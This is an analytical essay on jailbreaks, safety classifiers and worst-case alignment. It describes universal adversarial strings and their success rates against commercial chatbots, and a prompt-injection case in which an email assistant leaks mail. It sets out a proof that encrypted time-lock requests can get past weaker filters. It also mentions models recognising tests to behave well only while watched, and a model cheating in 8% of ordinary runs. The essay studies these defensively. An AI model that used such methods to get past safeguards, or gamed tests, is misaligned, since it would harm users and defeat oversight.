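Redwood's September retrospective called the tone of the project's first announcement too positive. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury. The team "fell well short of that target", since even random sampling still turned up failures. Ziegler told Filan the results were "a little bit disappointing".

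Redwood Research blamed much of this on how it had run the project. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark that only hints at a throat cut the day before. The classifier therefore never trained on the worst failures. The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tools, so the contractors could repeat a few tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of those tricks instead of injuries.

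The classifier may also have been too small to learn much from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted passages harmless, although about two thirds of them described an injury. Redwood's conclusion seems fair: nobody should expect robustness to come easily in a hard setting, but the project gave little evidence about what better methods could achieve on a more suitable task.

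Redwood's more basic criticism of its own project was that it had chosen the wrong kind of failure. A classifier can miss an injury because it misunderstood the passage. In Christiano's terms this is a benign failure. A larger model would make fewer of them, but researchers would learn little about alignment from that improvement. The catastrophes Redwood feared most, such as an AI breaking into a data centre and showing its operators false readings, require skill, and an AI can avoid them simply by not attempting them.

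To imitate such cases, Redwood suggested counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the language model itself instead of a filter. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and one that could describe an injury should be able to learn not to. Ziegler also wished the team had defined the forbidden outcome narrowly and trained against a wider category around it. Passages that fell only in the wider category, which the experiment counted as failures, would then have served as a safety margin. The team tested neither idea because it moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check.

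### Screening chatbots for a few dangerous subjects

Commercial chatbots provide the nearest later test. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added separate classifiers that detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway. Language models wrote most of the classifiers' training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

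Anthropic narrowed the goal further by focusing on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon needs correct help with many steps and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting full detail on each of ten steps has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten, whereas a universal jailbreak would give detailed answers for nearly all of them.

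In February 2025, the programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak which worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. That is true, especially if several people pooled their partial successes. However, even the most successful participant in Anthropic's first trial got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions across all their attempts.

That trial offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No single report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude, which made it unusable. Redwood's filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences because another sentence would do just as well, whereas a chatbot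 that refuses a harmless question leaves the person without an answer.

Anthropic then built a version that refused far less. It cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 4.4% is weaker evidence than it looks because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to the defence.

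A public trial in February 2025 let attackers adapt. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the 339 people who passed at least one of the eight levels spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers as successful attacks came in.

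### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the older design further and then tested three replacements. They counted a serious failure whenever a single attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious failures | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
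|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which judges requests and replies separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that judges each reply together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a cheaper classifier screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a check on the chatbot's internal calculations screening first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

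Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure. The attack that caused it took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions, whereas four of the 13 attacks on the older design had worked on all of them. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

The improvement is probably real but smaller than the headline figures. Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% reduction, which is correct relative to the 0.38% from 2025. But the older design refused 0.073% when tested in 2026, and the reduction from that rate is about a third. The gain in robustness is uncertain because serious failures were so rare. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

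A universal jailbreak can exist even when paid testers find none. They found none for the third system in the table, but outside experts later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### How much a narrow target helps

Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests, but outside testers have found a similar pattern. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that the time needed to get help with biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

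*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, gives the most direct measure of how much a narrow target helps. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took about ten minutes. Davies attributed the difference to companies having invested in protecting against a few kinds of request. A narrow target may therefore help mainly because it lets a company concentrate its effort. More capable models were barely more resistant in general, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation, which fits the evidence from Go.

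The difference between companies is larger still. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It warned that this is "not a certificate of safety", since it had not tried every attack and a skilled attacker could do better than its automated one.

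Even a narrow category of forbidden content has no exact boundary, so some legitimate requests are refused. A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, but the wrongly refused requests come disproportionately from people who work near the forbidden subjects. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still refused work in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

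Companies can also repair a safeguard after someone breaks it. A jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted the US government to impose export controls. The model returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Christiano had recommended this kind of repair to Yudkowsky, and it is enough as long as the damage done beforehand is tolerable.

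The pessimistic claim that catastrophic failures are not much easier to prevent than failures in general therefore looks too strong if prevention means making attacks harder. Attackers need hours or thousands of dollars where they once needed minutes, and the defenses now burden harmless users fairly little. The claim still stands if prevention means a guarantee, because no developer has shown that even one of these narrow categories is free of failures. The added difficulty deters a person with a limited budget whom the company may notice and ban, but it would do less against an AI system in training, which can make hundreds of thousands of attempts without anyone deciding to attack.

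These safeguards also address a different danger from the one Christiano most wanted to rule out. They stop people from misusing a chatbot that would otherwise help them, and they fail when a classifier fails to detect harmful text, as Redwood's did. Training a model not to competently pursue a goal of its own might be easier, as Redwood hoped, because the model only has to refrain, or it might be harder, because the model could recognise the tests and behave well until they were over.

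## What the 2023 attacks on aligned chatbots were taken to show

Anthropic's classifiers screen a chatbot that already refuses many harmful requests by itself. Developers call the training behind those refusals "alignment", so when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, its alignment has failed in their sense of the word. Attacks on chatbots therefore seemed to settle part of a dispute that had relied on an analogy with image classifiers, whose mistakes, such as labeling a panda an ostrich, are failures of vision. Two papers from the summer of 2023, both of which Nicholas Carlini worked on, tested whether alignment in the developers' sense survives a deliberate attack.

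### Weak attacks on text, strong attacks through images

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether chatbots stay aligned when a user searches for the worst possible input. They first tried to make models produce an offensive phrase, using two existing attack programs that could add at most 30 tokens to a conversation. The better program succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model without alignment training, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot with such training.

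These figures could have reflected either effective alignment training or weak attacks. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They tried enormous numbers of short texts on GPT-2 until they found some that made it produce a very unlikely word, then gave the attack programs the same task. The better program solved 11% of the tests, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failures against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

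Text is hard to attack automatically because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. Chatbots that accept images let attackers adjust pixels instead. Carlini and colleagues attacked four open models of this kind by adjusting an image of random noise, and every attack succeeded. The harm was mild, mostly abuse and bad advice, but the researchers conjectured that better text attacks would give the same control over text-only chatbots. They added that a single successful attack could be devastating if advanced models could threaten humanity, as some alignment researchers believe.

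### One string, many chatbots

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) confirmed the conjecture in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program used open models to search for a string of text that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a chatbot comply. A string tuned on 25 harmful requests to Vicuna worked on 98% of 100 new ones, and a string tuned on Meta's Llama 2 chatbot worked on 84%.

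Strings tuned on small open models also worked on several other open chatbots and on commercial ones whose parameters the team could not see. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each commercial model answered.

| Model | Request alone | With one string | With at least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (the smaller "instant" version) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
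| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, somewhat overstate how often the attack worked, because the team generated eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

The newer models did better, but Zou and colleagues doubted that alignment training was making chatbots more robust. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and its imitator. Claude 2 may therefore have looked robust only because nobody had tuned a string on an imitation of Claude. Vicuna's training also makes the result for GPT-3.5 less general than it looks. But the strings worked on PaLM 2 as well, so imitation cannot fully explain why they transferred.

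### The pessimistic reading

Pessimists had needed to assume that image classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial attacks because of how learning works in general, not because of anything specific to images. The 2023 results supported that assumption because the problem, still unsolved for images, had reappeared in language models, which were a different type of network with a different task.

Zou and colleagues drew the comparison themselves, writing that developers of image classifiers almost never use the best defences in practice because these need a lot of computing, reduce ordinary accuracy and stop only a narrow range of attacks. They took this history as a reason to look for rigorous alternatives to repairing a model that can already produce harmful text. In a footnote, they said they used "alignment" only to mean not generating harmful content. They believed their results would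 probably apply to other alignment goals too, but ran no experiments on them.

In his talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini stated the pessimistic reading more directly. He said it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned under normal questioning, but that the researchers want a model that is aligned in the worst case. Alignment training had changed GPT-3.5's typical behaviour much more than its worst-case behaviour. The model answered fewer than 2% of the harmful requests when the team simply asked, and 48 times as many when the team also tried the four strings.

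Zou and colleagues also cited a conjecture by Yotam Wolf and others that predicts this pattern. It holds that if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt will still bring it out. The results from Zou's group fit the conjecture but do not prove it, because they cover only a few successful attacks on 2023 models, and future training methods might not leave such prompts.

### Whose aims a tricked chatbot serves

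A jailbroken chatbot does what its user wants. It does not deceive that user or pursue its own plan, and it still behaves normally with everyone else. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose therefore argued that a jailbreak is a way of controlling an AI, and so is not evidence that AI is hard to control. One reader in the discussion of Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was puzzled by this argument. Another explained that a person has to carry out the jailbreak, and a third wanted people to distinguish misuse from misalignment more often, because the two need different solutions.

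Under Christiano's definition of alignment, a jailbroken chatbot is still aligned with its user but not with its developer, which makes adversarial robustness and alignment easy to confuse. Christiano also counted serving an outside attacker as a benign failure, so the 2023 attacks are not examples of the malign failures that worried him most.

The essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces the confusion to the word "alignment", which people first used for the problem of building an AI that someone can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. Refusing to help a stranger do harm is a different property, and a system could have either one without the other.

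The distinction is less reassuring when the attacker and the user are different people. Carlini and colleagues described an assistant that reads its user's email, where an outsider could send a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant leak private correspondence, an attack called prompt injection. The assistant still has no goal of its own, but it is now working against the person it is supposed to help, which its developer did not want either.

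*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that attack programs often use one language model to jailbreak another, so the attacker does not have to be a person. FAR AI's argument about helper models requires only that the helper be vulnerable to such attacks, not that it have bad motives. The reply about misuse therefore answers the claim that jailbreaks reveal hidden goals, but not the claim that they make a model an unreliable supervisor.

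### Refusal as a thin layer

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting enormous amounts of text, and learn to refuse in a much shorter stage afterwards. Several findings suggest that this later training changes the model only superficially. In both 2023 papers, a model that had begun to comply usually continued. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal representation. People can also remove refusals by training a model a little more.

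Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, concluded that the alarm about jailbreaks was misplaced. Before developers trained chatbots on human feedback, language models often produced bigoted text for people who had not asked for it, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica within days for this reason. The training largely solved that problem, but they argued that it would never stop a skilled adversary, who can train a model from scratch or pay someone to remove the refusals from an open one. They therefore thought society has to protect the things these adversaries would attack, such as software and social media.

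Narayanan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI systems that might turn against people. They argued that well-funded criminals and governments will use AI to do harm before any AI does so on its own, so it hardly matters whether alignment training would also stop a rogue AI. This does not follow, because defences against outsiders may not work against a system that already has its developer's permission to change code and run experiments. But they were no more optimistic than Carlini about the training itself, and advised against relying on it to prevent catastrophe unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

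If refusal is a thin layer, it may never have depended on the model's values, so a jailbreak is weaker evidence that those values are bad. Ordinary good behaviour is also weaker evidence of good values, because a model that declines to help with a crime may have learned only that certain requests call for certain replies.

### Filters and later attacks

The attack strings from Zou and colleagues looked like gibberish, so a filter could spot them. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that companies run most chatbots centrally and can scan for such text. Claude's website already seemed to have a filter, since it sometimes returned no answer. Zou and colleagues expected filters to fail, just as detectors for altered images had, and in at least one case they got past Claude's by starting with an innocent-looking word game.

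*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* cites later studies in which people got most leading models to comply with harmful requests by rephrasing them in ordinary language, without adding gibberish. Automatic attacks had missed this weakness. Companies had meanwhile updated some models to resist Zou's strings, but outsiders could not tell whether those models had become more robust or only recognised that attack. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares this process to the arms race in computer security, where a patch stops one attack but leaves many similar ones available.

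Text filters have still done much better than the early image detectors. An image detector had to find traces of a tiny change, with nothing else to examine except the classifier's one-word answer, such as "cat". A text filter can check both the meaning of a request and the content of the reply. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* acknowledges this as an argument against its own pessimism and cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example.

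Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend than images, because an image can have a million values to adjust while a prompt might have a thousand words. He was more worried about testing defences. He could find out in two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked, but he thought nobody could do that for a language model.

### Can anyone measure progress?

Two position papers from February 2025 developed this worry. Rando and colleagues republished theirs at a 2026 conference under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. One reason they give is that human experts still find stronger attacks on chatbots than automated methods do, whereas the reverse is true for image classifiers. A defender therefore cannot generate strong attacks on chatbots in bulk to train against.

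Grading is also difficult. Researchers usually use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and a defence filters answers with a copy of the same judge. The filter blocks every answer the judge would flag, so the defence gets a perfect score even though the missed 10% still reach the user.

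*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* gives much the same diagnosis but is more hopeful about a remedy. It recommends studying small problems with exact answers, such as extracting a secret key from a model trained to reveal it only when the input contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would know that a successful attack exists, and a program could check whether someone had found it. The paper also warns that independent testers may not expose weak chatbot defences as they did weak image defences, because each attempt takes so much computing and human effort. If so, a defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has seriously attacked it.

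Rando and colleagues answered the objection that newer models are clearly harder to attack by saying that the field may have reduced average-case failures but has "barely improved" worst-case security. That division leaves out safeguards such as Anthropic's, which make jailbreaks much slower to find without ruling them out. The paper's new title is therefore too strong for the few dangerous subjects where companies have worked hardest to prevent misuse, but it fits better elsewhere, since most models still produce harmful text under attack.

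### A proof that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that screens prompts for an untrusted model and uses less compute than the model. The filter's designers can send the model questions but cannot look inside it. The paper proves that, for some models, no such filter can work. *Lecture 18* of an MIT course (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) explains the argument.

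1. Writing a prompt involves many small choices, such as whether to begin with "hi" or "hello". A program that writes prompts makes these choices with random numbers.
2. An attacker replaces the random numbers with an encrypted harmful request. Encrypted text looks random, so the prompt reads like any other.
3. To decrypt the request, the reader has to solve a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.
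4. The model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.
5. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The standard puzzle is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. Suppose n is 77 and the starting number is 2. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but only the remainder after dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, affects the answer. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With very large primes and a trillion squarings, the puzzle's creator can still use this shortcut to finish almost at once, while anyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

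The result depends on these assumptions:

- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model can take t steps in a row, the filter can take fewer than t^ε, where ε is a constant below 1. If t were a trillion and ε were 0.5, the filter would have fewer than a million steps. Running many processors side by side would not help it.
- Time-lock puzzles are secure. Cryptographers believe that repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes, but nobody has proved it.
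- Ordinary prompts vary enough to hide a message, and harmful requests are a small share of all possible messages. Otherwise harmless prompts would often decode into harmful ones by accident.
- The filter has to let ordinary prompts through. A filter that blocks everything is safe but useless.
- Someone has built the model to look for hidden messages and obey them.

The last assumption matters most. The theorem shows that for any honest model, someone could construct a malicious version that behaves normally on almost all ordinary prompts and that no fast filter can protect. Gluch and colleagues state that it does not show that an arbitrary chatbot already in use can be jailbroken. Ball and colleagues admit that the malicious model may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to take more than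 $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

The proof is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks of honestly trained chatbots and better evidence about untrustworthy models. It resembles Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a trigger the tester could not produce, except that the proof concerns a trigger the filter cannot recognise. Both cases require a model that is already malign, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one.

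Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters that read a model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. The proof uses a definition of harm chosen for the purpose. The result is most relevant when nobody can judge the harm by reading the answer. A complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers is one example, whereas instructions for a weapon are much easier to recognise.

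From these results, Ball and colleagues concluded that no filter outside a model can make it safe. That is right if "safe" means a guarantee that holds for every possible model. A filter can still stop most attacks on a particular chatbot, and the theorem does not cover filters that examine the model's internal calculations, as Anthropic's newest system does. The theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although developers would then have to make sure the filter was aligned.

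### Assessments in 2026

In June 2026, the US government cited national security when it imposed export controls over the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for every customer. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said the government had not explained its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic believed the concern was a method of jailbreaking Fable 5, but the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known software flaws. The suspension lasted three weeks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

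Narayanan and colleagues had argued that jailbreaks of a simple chatbot are more like lapses in content moderation, which rarely do severe damage individually, than like holes in software security, where one failure can be catastrophic. They expected the comparison with content moderation to fit less well as AI systems gained autonomy. The government's order suggests that officials thought this had happened, though the one demonstration Anthropic described does not show that they were right.

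Strong safeguards on one model also do little to stop an attacker who can use another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 in FAR AI's July tests.

By December, independent companies were routinely measuring how well models refuse harmful requests under attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests whether models still refuse harmful requests despite common jailbreak techniques, and whether they still answer harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 tries against the first model and 12 against the second. Real attempts are not independent,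 so these numbers of tries are only a rough guide.

Gray Swan separately measures how often models misbehave when there is no attacker. In its tests of ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. That figure is closer to what Christiano meant by misalignment than any jailbreak rate is, and a filter that stopped every jailbreak would not necessarily lower it.
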